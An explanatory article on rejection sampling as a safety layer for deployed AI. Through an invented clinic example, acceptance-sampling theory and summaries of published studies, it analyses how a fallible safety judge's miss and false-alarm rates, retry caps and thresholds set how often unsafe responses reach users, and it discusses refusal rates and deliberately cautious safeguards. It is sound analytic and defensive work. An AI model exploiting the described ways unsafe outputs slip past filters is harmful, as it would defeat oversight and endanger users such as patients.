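# Rejection sampling as a safety layer for deployed AI: retries, thresholds and judge errors

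## How a generate-then-filter system works and what inspection theory calls its parts

Rejection sampling controls what a language model delivers without changing the model. The system draws a response from the model and runs a separate check on it. If the response fails, the system draws another, and it continues until a response passes or it reaches a limit. The name comes from statistics, where it means sampling from a restricted distribution by drawing from the unrestricted one and discarding whatever falls outside the restriction. In a safety layer, the restriction is that the response must pass the safety check.

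Rejection sampling works because a language model's output is random. The same prompt can produce a sound answer on one draw and a dangerous one on the next, so a system that discards the dangerous answer has a fair chance of getting a sound one by trying again. But the check makes mistakes, and each new draw is another chance for one. How many draws to allow, how strict to make the check and how much error to tolerate in it are quantitative questions. Factories have dealt with similar questions for about a century, under the name acceptance sampling, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

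### One request, from prompt to delivery

Suppose a clinic offers its patients a health assistant (the clinic and its numbers are invented). A patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding, so a response that calls the combination harmless is unsafe.

The model receives her question along with the clinic's standing instructions. It writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to probabilities it computes, so a second run can produce a different response. The finished response then goes to a judge before anything reaches the patient. A judge is whatever accepts or rejects a candidate response. It can be a classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories), a general language model prompted to assess whether the answer could harm someone,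 a test suite if the output is code, or a person.

The clinic's judge scores each response from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer, and the clinic has set the threshold at 0.8. Suppose the first response tells the patient that an occasional ibuprofen is fine, and scores 0.35. The judge rejects it, and the patient never sees it. The system then generates a second response from the same prompt. This one advises against ibuprofen and suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives. It scores 0.93, so the patient receives it.

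The retry cap, N, is the maximum number of responses the system will draw for one request, counting the first. If N = 3 and the judge rejects all three, the patient gets the fallback, which might be a refusal, a fixed text with the pharmacy's phone number, another model's answer or a reply from a human. The fallback deserves as much thought as the judge, because people with the hardest questions are the most likely to see it.

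Many real classifiers score harm instead of safety, so the system rejects outputs that score above the threshold rather than below it. The rest of the procedure is the same. A judge that returns only pass or fail, like a test suite, has its threshold built in.

### Accepting the first pass, picking the best of N, and blocking

The clinic's system delivers the first response that passes. People often confuse this with two other designs that can use exactly the same judge.

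Best-of-N systems draw all N responses, score them, and deliver the one with the highest score. In the pure form, the system rejects nothing, so the user always receives a response, even when all N are bad. Block-only systems draw one response (N = 1), and if the judge rejects it, the user receives the fallback.

When a system accepts the first response that passes, that response is an ordinary sample from the model, conditional on having passed. Best-of-N favours whichever response the judge scores highest, including one it scores too highly. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) relies on this property of first-pass acceptance in a hybrid of the two designs, which filters a response as it is written instead of after it is finished. At each step, the algorithm draws K candidate continuations and accepts the first whose estimated chance of leading to a safe output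 reaches a threshold. If all K fail, it takes the highest-scoring one. For the warfarin question, that would be a poor last resort, because the best of several rejected answers may still be dangerous.

Developers' own documents mostly describe blocking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a system with one classifier on prompts and another on outputs. It reports that the classifiers added refusals in 0.38% of 5,000 conversations sampled from the company's Claude.ai service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, in which a detector that needs very little compute reads the model's internal activations as it writes and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier. A weighted combination of their scores gives the verdict, and a single flag blocks everything that would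 have followed. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. It does not redraw. One reason may be that it judges the response while streaming it to the user, and a second draw cannot take back what the user has already read. The clinic's system avoids this problem because the patient sees nothing until a response is finished and approved.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, uses another model as its fallback. When the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its outputs), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said that this affected under 5% of sessions and that it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious. By the autumn, Opus 5 had taken over the flagged biology requests, according to Anthropic's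 help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If users turn switching off, a block pauses the conversation instead. The current version, Fable 5.2, still has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Under the instructions in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer may list up to three fallback models, which are tried in order. Each must differ from the others and from the model that received the request, so the built-in mechanism never draws twice from the same model. A chain of fallbacks somewhat resembles the clinic's loop, except that every attempt comes from a different model with its own safeguards. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic also sends its later turns directly to the fallback model for about an hour, because the original model's attempts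 "would predictably be declined again". Redrawing changes the response but not the request, so it can help only when the problem is in the particular response. Anthropic's expectation is therefore reasonable when the classifier is reacting to the request.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, also blocks answers that fail its check and shows a standard message instead. Its developers' decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), describes the check as a single call to the language model GPT-4o after each answer.

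DoorDash's support chatbot for its delivery workers does use redrawing. In *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a system that generates an answer from help articles, checks it, and may retry with a new check. They consider the resulting delay a notable drawback and suggest handing problem cases to human agents. They report that the checks cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance issues by 99%, but they do not separate the effect of retries from that of plain rejection, or give a retry cap.

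Some software libraries offer redrawing as an option. LLPhant's *Guardrails*, part of an open-source toolkit for PHP, lets a programmer pass, retry, block or reroute a response. Its example retries until the output is valid JSON, a structured data format. Redrawing is easiest in cases like this because a JSON syntax checker hardly ever errs, whereas judging whether medical advice is safe is much harder.

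None of these developers describes best-of-N as a safety filter in a live product. *C-SafeGen* (2026) calls whole-response rejection sampling often computationally infeasible and resamples parts of a response instead. This objection is strong when nearly every draw fails, but much weaker when most requests pass on the first draw, as one would hope of a health assistant.

### The judge's two errors

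A response is either safe or unsafe, and the judge either accepts or rejects it. Three probabilities determine how often each combination occurs. The unsafe rate, p, is the probability that a fresh response to a given prompt is unsafe. The miss rate, b, is the probability that the judge accepts an unsafe response, and the false alarm rate, a, is the probability that it rejects a safe one. For the warfarin question, let p = 0.02, b = 0.10 and a = 0.05, again as illustrations. On average, 10,000 responses to it would divide as follows.

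| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Response is safe | (1 − p)(1 − a): 9,310 | False alarm, (1 − p)a: 490 |
| Response is unsafe | Miss, pb: 20 | p(1 − b): 180 |
| All draws | 9,330 | 670 |

The bottom row gives the pass rate, s, which is the probability that the judge accepts one draw:

s = pb + (1 − p)(1 − a)

The rejection probability is r = 1 − s, which here is 1 − 0.933 = 0.067. Of the 670 rejected responses, 490 were safe, nearly three quarters, although the judge rejects only one safe response in twenty. This happens because safe responses greatly outnumber unsafe ones, so even a low false alarm rate produces most of the rejections.

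The leak probability is the probability that a request ends with the user receiving an unsafe response, and the outgoing unsafe rate is the share of delivered responses that are unsafe. With one draw per request and a harmless fallback, the leak probability is pb, or 20 in 10,000. The outgoing unsafe rate is pb/s, or 20 in 9,330, because it excludes requests that ended in the fallback. The two are nearly equal here, but they can differ widely when the judge rejects most draws, because the few unsafe responses that get through may still be a large share of those delivered.

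All of these numbers depend on the prompt. A question about the clinic's opening hours has a p close to zero, while a muddled question about five interacting drugs might have a p of one half. The judge's error rates vary because some unsafe answers are far easier to recognise than others. They also depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower b and raise a, or leave them unchanged.

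The literature on judges uses "false positive" in two opposite senses. In safety work, a positive is an alarm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines false positives as cases where a classifier fires on content outside its scope, which corresponds to *a*, and false negatives as in-scope content that it misses, which corresponds to *b*. In work on verifiers, the judges that check whether a model has solved a mathematics problem or written working code, a positive is a pass. A false positive is then a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, which corresponds to *b*. A false positive rate of 10% can therefore mean that a filter rejects one in ten harmless responses or that it accepts one in ten dangerous ones.

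Published refusal rates need similar care. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured is the share of all queries that were refused, correctly or mistakenly, so it is closer to r than to a. It is also an upper limit on the share of queries that were false alarms, since false alarms cannot outnumber refusals. It does not measure b. They tested for misses separately, by paying people to attack the system.

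### Acceptance sampling

Acceptance sampling means deciding whether to accept a batch of goods by inspecting a random sample of it. Most of its terminology comes from Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*. The practice became common during the Second World War, when armies were buying munitions in large quantities and could not test every round because firing a round uses it up. Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories and others developed the sampling tables of the American military standard MIL-STD-105, whose civilian successors are still in use.

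The batch is a lot. A basic plan for judging it consists of a sample size, n, and an acceptance number, c. The inspector takes n items at random, counts the defective ones and accepts the lot if there are c or fewer. Let n = 50 and c = 1, and write q for the lot's true defect rate. The lot passes if the sample contains no defective item or exactly one:

P(accept) = (1 − q)⁵⁰ + 50q(1 − q)⁴⁹

This is a case of the binomial formula that *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives for a continuing stream of lots.

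| True defect rate q | Probability that the plan accepts the lot |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 8% | 8% |

Plotting the right-hand column against the left gives the plan's operating characteristic (OC) curve. According to *Statistical Quality Control*, a director who was not a statistician suggested the name just before the war at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories in Maryland.

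Suppose the buyer and seller regard a defect rate of 1% as acceptable and 5% as unacceptable. The plan rejects 9% of the lots that are 1% defective. This is the producer's risk, the probability of rejecting a lot of acceptable quality. The plan also accepts 28% of the lots that are 5% defective. This is the consumer's risk, the probability of accepting a lot of unacceptable quality. The customary limits are 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk, so the plan exceeds both. Lowering c to 0 reduces the consumer's risk to 8% but raises the producer's risk to 39%. The inspector has to check more items to meet both limits. For a lot of 1,000, *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a plan with n = 134 and c = 3.

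### Where the analogy holds and where it bends

In inspection terms, the model is the production line, a response is an item and the judge is the inspector. A defective response is one that fails a written specification, whether or not it would hurt anybody. *Statistical Quality Control* notes that specifications commonly include a margin of safety, so an item can fail and still be fit for use. Anthropic built such a margin into its biology classifier, which blocks some content that is very likely benign. Whether a rejection inside the margin counts as a false alarm depends on where the specification sets the limit, so anyone measuring a must settle that first.

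The false alarm rate resembles the producer's risk and the miss rate resembles the consumer's risk, but they have different causes. The two risks in the table above come from the luck of the sample, and would be there even if the inspector never misjudged an item. The error rates a and b come from misjudging individual responses. (Textbooks write α and β for the two risks, which makes the mix-up easy.)

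In a generate-then-filter system, the judge examines every response. Inspectors call this screening, or 100% inspection. *Attribute Sampling Plans* presents it as the only way to be certain that every item meets the standard, but it provides that certainty only if the inspector makes no mistakes. A judge with b = 0.10 lets through a tenth of the unsafe responses. After filtering, the clinic can use a sampling plan to check whether the filter is working, by treating one day's delivered responses as a lot and having a pharmacist review a random sample.

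The redraw fits the comparison with factory inspection least well. The closest factory practice is rectification, in which the inspector replaces each defective item found with a good one and examines every remaining item in a rejected lot. Rectification limits the average defect rate of outgoing goods, however bad the incoming goods are, because the worst lots fail and full inspection then clears them of defects. For lots of 2,000 with n = 50 and c = 2, *Attribute Sampling Plans* puts the limit at about 2.7%.

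A redraw offers no such guarantee, because the replacement comes from the same model and prompt and has to pass the same fallible judge. A factory, by contrast, does not keep remaking a rejected part until it passes inspection. If the clinic's judge kept its error rates on a prompt where p was 0.9 instead of 0.02, about 49% of the responses it accepted would be unsafe. Most draws on such prompts are rejected, so these prompts also use far more than their share of the retries.

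## What extra draws do to the failure rate

Whether a retry does more good than harm depends on the prompt. The probabilities are easiest to work out for a single prompt first, and then for a mix of prompts of different difficulty.

### One prompt, up to N draws

Suppose the draws for a prompt are independent and the judge's error rates for that prompt are the same on every draw. Fresh runs of the same model on the same prompt fit these assumptions well. If the system instead shows the model its rejected response and asks for a better one, each draw depends on the one before.

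As before, the judge rejects a draw with probability r and lets an unsafe response through with probability pb. It rejects all N draws with probability rᴺ, so the system returns an answer with probability 1 − rᴺ.

For an unsafe response to reach the user on draw k, the judge must reject the first k − 1 draws and then miss. The probability of this is rᵏ⁻¹pb. Adding up draws 1 to N gives a geometric series, and its sum is the leak probability:

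leak probability = pb(1 + r + r² + … + rᴺ⁻¹) = (pb/s)(1 − rᴺ)

Dividing this by the probability of an answer cancels N and gives pb/s, the outgoing unsafe rate for the prompt. The same share of the answers users receive to this prompt is therefore unsafe whether the system allows one draw or a hundred. Extra draws produce more answers, and the number of unsafe answers increases in proportion.

Redrawing can make up for a judge's false alarms but not its misses. If the judge rejects a safe response, the system draws again, and the next safe response may well pass. Once the judge passes an unsafe response, sampling stops, so no later draw can correct the error.

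*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same result for any fallible problem-solver with a fallible checker, and states it in terms of odds. The judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a response is safe by (1 − a)/b. For the clinic's judge, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the factor is 9.5. The warfarin question has p = 0.02, so the odds that a response is safe are 49 to 1 before judging and about 466 to 1 after acceptance. A redraw does not multiply the odds again, because the new response also starts at 49 to 1.

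Aksu also gives the average number of draws per request, (1 − rᴺ)/s. The leak probability is pb times this number, so every draw carries the same risk, pb.

### An ordinary prompt and a hard one

The warfarin question is an example of the clinic's ordinary prompts. For a hard prompt, suppose a patient asks about the dose of a drug whose official guidance changed after the model was trained. The model nearly always recommends the old dose, which doctors now consider dangerous, so let p = 0.95. Suppose the judge's error rates stay the same. Like all the clinic's numbers, these are made up for illustration.

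The pass rate for the hard prompt is 0.095 + 0.0475 = 0.1425, and pb/s is 0.095/0.1425, or two thirds. The judge still catches nine in ten unsafe responses, but the model writes nineteen of them for every safe one, so among the responses that pass, unsafe ones outnumber safe ones by two to one.

With a single draw, an unsafe answer to the hard prompt reaches the patient only 9.5% of the time, because the judge rejects most responses and the patient gets the fallback. Retries replace those fallbacks with answers, two thirds of which are unsafe. The probability that the patient gets an unsafe answer rises to about 36% at N = 5 and 52% at N = 10.

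Now let 1% of the clinic's requests be hard and the rest ordinary.

| Retry cap N | Leaks, ordinary prompt | Leaks, hard prompt | Leaks, all requests | No answer, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 9.5% | 0.29% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 17.6% | 0.39% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.21% | 24.6% | 0.46% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.21% | 35.8% | 0.57% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.21% | 52.3% | 0.74% | 0.2% |
| No limit | 0.21% | 66.7% | 0.88% | 0% |

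The first retry seems worthwhile. For every 10,000 requests, raising the cap from 1 to 2 gives about 630 more patients an answer, and between nine and ten of those answers are unsafe. Raising it from 5 to 10 gives only 25 more patients an answer, and about 17 of those answers are unsafe, because nearly all the requests still unanswered by then are hard ones.

With no filter, 2.9% of requests would end in an unsafe answer. The filter with a single draw cuts this rate to a tenth, as expected from a judge that misses one unsafe response in ten. With ten draws, the rate rises to a quarter of the unfiltered rate, so retries undo part of the filter's benefit.

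A lower retry cap limits the damage on hard prompts but doesn't improve the answers. To cut the hard prompt's outgoing unsafe rate to 1%, the clinic would need a judge with a miss rate of about 0.05%, two hundred times lower than its current judge's. Alternatively, it could lower p, for instance by giving the model the current dosing guidance.

### Why late acceptances are less trustworthy

For any single prompt, an answer accepted on the tenth draw is exactly as trustworthy as one accepted on the first. This is not true across a mix of prompts when the system cannot identify which are hard.

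The example again has 10,000 requests, 9,900 ordinary and 100 hard. On the first draw, the judge rejects about 663 responses to ordinary prompts and 86 to hard ones. On the second draw, it rejects about 44 responses to ordinary prompts and 74 to hard ones. Hard prompts, which are 1% of all requests, therefore make up most of those rejected twice.

| Draw on which the judge accepts | Chance that the prompt is hard, before this draw | Unsafe share of answers accepted on this draw |
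|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 11% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 62% | 14% |
| 4 | 95% | 51% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 65% |

The judge's standard and error rates stay the same on every draw, and only the mix of prompts changes. A rejection is evidence about the prompt as well as the response, but a system that simply draws again doesn't use the evidence about the prompt. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) use the same inference to save computing in *More Bang for the Buck*. Repeated failures suggest that a problem is hard, so they move on to another problem after each failure.

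Over all the clinic's traffic, the outgoing unsafe rate rises from 0.32% at N = 1 to 0.74% at N = 10. The rate for each prompt does not change with N, but hard prompts supply a growing share of the answers as N increases.

### The ceiling on code benchmarks

The argument that a fallible judge limits what redrawing can achieve comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). The paper studies accuracy in programming, where other researchers had hoped that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed a set of tests. This works if the tests catch every wrong program, but most tests do not.

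HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming tasks, each with a limited set of tests. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. Stroebl and colleagues used the limited tests as the judge and the extended tests as the truth, so a program that passed the first set but failed the second counted as a miss. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

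Weaker models had more wrong programs among those that passed. In many cases, the share of a weak model's passing programs that were correct was lower than a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt. The weak model then cannot catch up by making more attempts, because the share of its passing programs that are correct stays at 1 − pb/s, with "wrong" in place of "unsafe".

They then gave one point for a correct program and none for giving up, and subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a wrong program that passed the tests. For every limit up to 200 attempts, they averaged the score over 1,000 random orderings of the 200 samples. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. If the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. The score did not count computing, so the only reason to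 stop was the risk of a wrong answer.

The error rate among accepted programs rose with the number of attempts, even though each draw is independent of the last. This happened because most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. The easy ones dropped out after a few attempts, so later attempts were mostly on hard tasks.

Stroebl and colleagues also built a two-type model much like the clinic's. With their values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.13, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.87. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs (b = 0.25) and never reject a correct one (a = 0), so pb/s is 3.6% for easy tasks and 63% for hard ones. The 67% for the clinic's invented hard prompt is therefore close to a rate researchers have observed, though in code and with a less accurate judge.

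The limit of five attempts does not hold for every model. The error rate climbed steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but much more gradually for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models. For those models, the best number of attempts was much higher when wrong answers did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The best number also depends heavily on how much harm a miss does. The same scoring applied to the clinic would justify three draws if a leak did four times as much harm as a safe answer does good, and only one if it did a hundred times as much.

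### An exact formula and its uses

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, turned the ceiling into an exact formula for the probability of success. With the judge's error rates defined as before, the probability of delivering a correct answer is

((1 − p)(1 − a)/s)(1 − rᴺ)

Iyengar writes *a* for the probability that a draw is both correct and accepted, which shortens the published formula to (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). As N grows, the probability of success approaches a ceiling of a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

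Iyengar derived this formula for a system that draws all N responses and picks one at random from those the judge accepts. The proof gives each response a random arrival time, so picking an accepted response at random is the same as taking the first accepted one to arrive. The formula therefore also covers a system that stops at the first accepted response.

The success probability and the leak probability add up to 1 − rᴺ, and both rise with N. Whether redrawing is worthwhile therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. In most benchmarks it is no worse, so more draws can only help. But when a wrong answer could cause a haemorrhage, the rise in leaks may matter far more than the rise in successes.

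A fallible judge lowers the success rate by at most N times the average of pb, compared with a judge that never misses. A system can therefore look nearly as good as one with a perfect judge in a trial with two or three draws, but much worse with fifty. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *ROC-n-reroll* that performance with little compute generally cannot be used to predict performance with a lot, whether the system accepts the first output that passes or picks the one with the highest score.

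Iyengar's forecasts use more information than the early success rate. They are based on estimates of how difficulty and judge errors vary from task to task, made from a pilot in which someone has labelled which responses are correct. With a simulated judge and 32 pilot samples per task, the forecasts were off by 1.9 percentage points on average for caps up to 8,192 draws, compared with 7.6 for extrapolating the early success curve. With real software tests as the judge, the advantage shrank to about 0.6 points.

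For the same average success rate, retries help less when tasks vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Using the measured solve rates of individual problems, Iyengar finds that ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution on 61% of them. The figure would be 96% if every problem were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

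The clinic could make the same mistake by putting its average unsafe rate, 2.9%, into the leak formula. The result is a leak probability of about 0.32%, however many draws the system allows, but the true figure at N = 10 is 0.74%. From the same average, the clinic would also expect almost no patients to be left without an answer after five draws, when about one in 200 would be.

Iyengar also found that a fixed set of tests missed a larger share of the wrong programs written by stronger models. On HumanEval, the miss rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small and early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so p is lower, but its mistakes are harder to catch, so b is higher. Weaker models still have more wrong programs among those that pass because they write more wrong programs overall. If the clinic upgraded its model, it would have to measure b again, and it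 should not assume that pb would fall as fast as p.

### Measuring late acceptances

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the decline in trustworthiness directly. They were choosing examples for training a model to solve math problems, and wanted to know whether solutions found only after many attempts were worth using. Qwen3-8B generated up to eight solutions to each problem, and an automatic judge compared the final answers with a reference. They sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one pass and at least one failure. Three mathematicians with doctorates checked 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from.

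| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions the mathematicians found wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is very unlikely to be. The sorting left out problems on which both of the first two solutions passed, which are probably the easiest, so 28% is not the error rate for all early acceptances. The automatic judge checked only final answers, so many of the errors were presumably in the reasoning. A solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning is a poor training example, but sound advice with a muddled explanation from the clinic's assistant might do no harm.

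Two language models checked larger samples from the same groups and flagged errors at far lower rates, though the rates still rose. One model's rates were 6.7%, 9.5% and 12.6%. If Rao and colleagues had relied on that model alone, they would have seen the error rate rise but badly underestimated how high it was.

They also prove that the expected error rate among such late acceptances keeps rising with the number of attempts, if the judge's miss rate is the same for every problem and it never rejects a correct solution. The rate approaches 100% in their model because the model allows for problems that the solver has almost no chance of solving. The clinic's rate levels off at two thirds only because one in twenty responses to even its hard prompt is safe.

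### Pairing models with judges

The ceiling depends on the model and the judge together. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pairing each of 12 language models as solver with each of the same 12 as judge, which gave 144 pairs. The problems came from nine sets, from Sudoku and school mathematics to general knowledge. The solver tried again until the judge accepted, up to ten times. If nothing passed, the system kept the last attempt. Keeping it is reasonable on a benchmark, where any answer might score a point, but it would be reckless for the clinic, where a rejected response to the hard prompt is unsafe more than 99% of the time.

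For each pair, Lu and colleagues calculated what they call the verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy without a judge. For a single prompt, this is p − pb/s. A single round of judging is enough to estimate it. The verifier gain predicted the actual improvement from redrawing considerably better with ten attempts than with three, which makes sense because it measures the limit that redrawing approaches.

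Pooling answers over many problems can still overstate the gain, because easy problems supply most of the answers accepted on the first draw. In the clinic's mix, 0.32% of the answers accepted on the first draw are unsafe, but with no limit on draws the figure would be 0.88%.

Judges were more likely to accept wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the solver's. Models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from a judge of a different family (a series of related models from one developer). In a wider comparison of 21 models, the strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because such models already check their work as they write. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If the clinic used one model as both author and judge, the judge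 would probably miss a large share of the mistakes that the model tends to make.

Judges helped most in mathematics and logic, where checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. They helped less with factual knowledge, because a judge that lacks the relevant fact can rarely verify an answer that depends on it. Drug interactions are largely factual, so a medical judge probably needs a reliable reference.

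### From correct answers to safe ones

All these experiments measured whether answers were correct. The same formulas apply to safety, since they require only that each response is either acceptable or not and that the judge sometimes errs. Stroebl and colleagues say that their theoretical results apply in any domain. However, the measured rates do not transfer to safety, because a judge that looks for dangerous advice may have a much lower miss rate than a limited set of software tests, or a higher one.

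A non-answer can also be more useful in the clinic than on a coding benchmark, where giving up counts as a failure. A fallback that sends the patient to a pharmacist may be the best available outcome for a hard question, and a retry that replaces that referral with an answer can leave the patient worse off, even if the answer is more likely safe than not.

Some evidence from safety research suggests that prompts differ as much as the argument requires. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, drawing 20 responses to each at several temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). Language models labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The models refused most requests consistently, but the label varied between responses for 18–28% of requests, depending on the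 model. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, the label still varied for 13–24% of requests over five draws.

The labels varied much more for some topics than for others. For 89% of requests about copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. This was true of none of the requests about self-harm, though there were only 15. Some of the variation was probably due to errors by the labelling models, since labels sometimes changed even at temperature zero, where responses should barely vary.

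Larsen's prompts were openly harmful requests, while the clinic's patients ask innocent questions that the model may get wrong, so the clinic cannot use his figures to estimate how many of its prompts are hard. The total leak rate depends heavily on the share of hard prompts. At N = 10, it would be about 0.27% if one request in a thousand were hard, and 2.8% if one in twenty were.

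## Setting the threshold and choosing among candidates

A stricter judge can lower the share of a prompt's answers that are unsafe, but more draws cannot. So far the clinic's judge has had fixed error rates of a = 0.05 and b = 0.10. Both result from its threshold of 0.8, which the clinic can change.

### One threshold, two error rates

Raising the threshold lowers b and raises a, and a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve displays the available pairs. For each threshold, it plots the share of safe responses that the judge accepts, 1 − a, against the share of unsafe responses that it accepts, b. The strictest thresholds are at the bottom left, where the judge accepts almost nothing, and the most lenient are at the top right. A judge that guessed at random would produce a straight diagonal. A good judge's curve rises steeply from the bottom left and then flattens. (The OC curve of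 a sampling plan has a similar name, but it describes decisions about whole lots.)

A straight line from the bottom left corner to the clinic's current point has a slope of (1 − a)/b = 9.5, which is the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that a response is safe. If the curve is concave, meaning that it flattens steadily along its whole length, raising the threshold increases this slope, so accepted responses are more likely to be safe.

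Suppose the clinic's judge has the error rates below, which are again invented, and 1% of requests are hard, as before.

| Threshold | a | b | No answer, N = 1 | Leaks, N = 1 | No answer, N = 3 | Leaks, N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 27% | 3.1% | 0.79% | 0.3% | 1.11% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 0.29% | 0.7% | 0.46% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 4% | 14.5% | 0.12% | 1.0% | 0.20% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 1.2% | 27.2% | 0.035% | 2.7% | 0.064% |
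| 0.99 | 50% | 0.2% | 51.5% | 0.006% | 14.1% | 0.013% |

### Why redrawing favours a stricter threshold

When a system only blocks, every false alarm leaves a patient without an answer, but when it can redraw, a false alarm usually just leads to one more draw. To answer about 97% of its patients with a single draw, the clinic would need the lenient threshold of 0.5, and 0.79% of requests would leak. With up to three draws, it could raise the threshold to 0.95, answer slightly more patients, and cut leaks to 0.064% of requests, a twelfth as many. The average request would take 1.35 draws.

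The stricter threshold also lowers the share of unsafe answers to the hard prompt, which retries could not do. That share is two thirds at 0.8, 23% at 0.95 and 7% at 0.99. Most patients who ask the hard question then get the fallback, even after three draws.

Some practitioners choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, J = 1 − a − b, a standard summary of a classifier's accuracy. In the table, that threshold is 0.8, where J is 0.85, compared with 0.74 at a threshold of 0.95. But the index weights false alarms and misses equally, and redrawing can repair only false alarms. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses systems that accept the first candidate that passes, and shows that their shortfall depends on both J and the pass rate, s. In this section's notation, a prompt's outgoing unsafe rate is p(1 − (1 − p)J/s), which is equal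 to pb/s. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers J but lowers s by a larger proportion, so the outgoing unsafe rate for the ordinary prompt falls from 0.21% to 0.03%.

The best threshold depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar found this in data from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues for AI agents to fix. A language model judge estimated the probability that each proposed fix was correct. With one attempt per issue, accepting only fixes that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method, which uses a labelled pilot sample, set no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

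Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the threshold rises, the accuracy of accepted answers approaches a limit set by the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom left corner. In the table, the factor (1 − a)/b reaches 250 at a threshold of 0.99. If 250 were its maximum, about 7% of the answers to the hard prompt would be unsafe at any stricter threshold. The unsafe share can reach zero if some safe responses score higher than every unsafe one.

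Results at lenient thresholds cannot predict this limit because they depend on the opposite end of the curve. On one school mathematics problem, Dorner and colleagues found that two judges gave similar accuracy at lenient thresholds, but that the accuracy diverged widely as the thresholds became stricter. The clinic would therefore have to test its judge at the threshold it intends to use.

Setting the threshold would also require knowing how well the judge separates responses to the same prompt, since a redraw only chooses between those. Judges tend to give higher scores to all responses to an easy task, so a curve that pools many tasks overstates this ability. In the SWE-Bench data, a correct fix outscored an incorrect one 79% of the time when the two could come from different issues, but only 75% when they came from the same issue.

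### Redwood Research's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported the original test of a very strict threshold combined with redrawing. It used a harmless task as a stand-in for systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on fan fiction, read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. The new sentence failed if it introduced an injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an existing injury was worse than the story had suggested. Even a bruise or a cut counted, as did illness and death. The task was simple enough that people without special training could recognise failures and small models could perform acceptably.

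The judge was a classifier with 304 million parameters, trained on 166,210 labelled examples. It gave each sentence a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning an injury was more likely. When a labeller was unsure about an example, the researchers counted it as an injury, to make the judge cautious.

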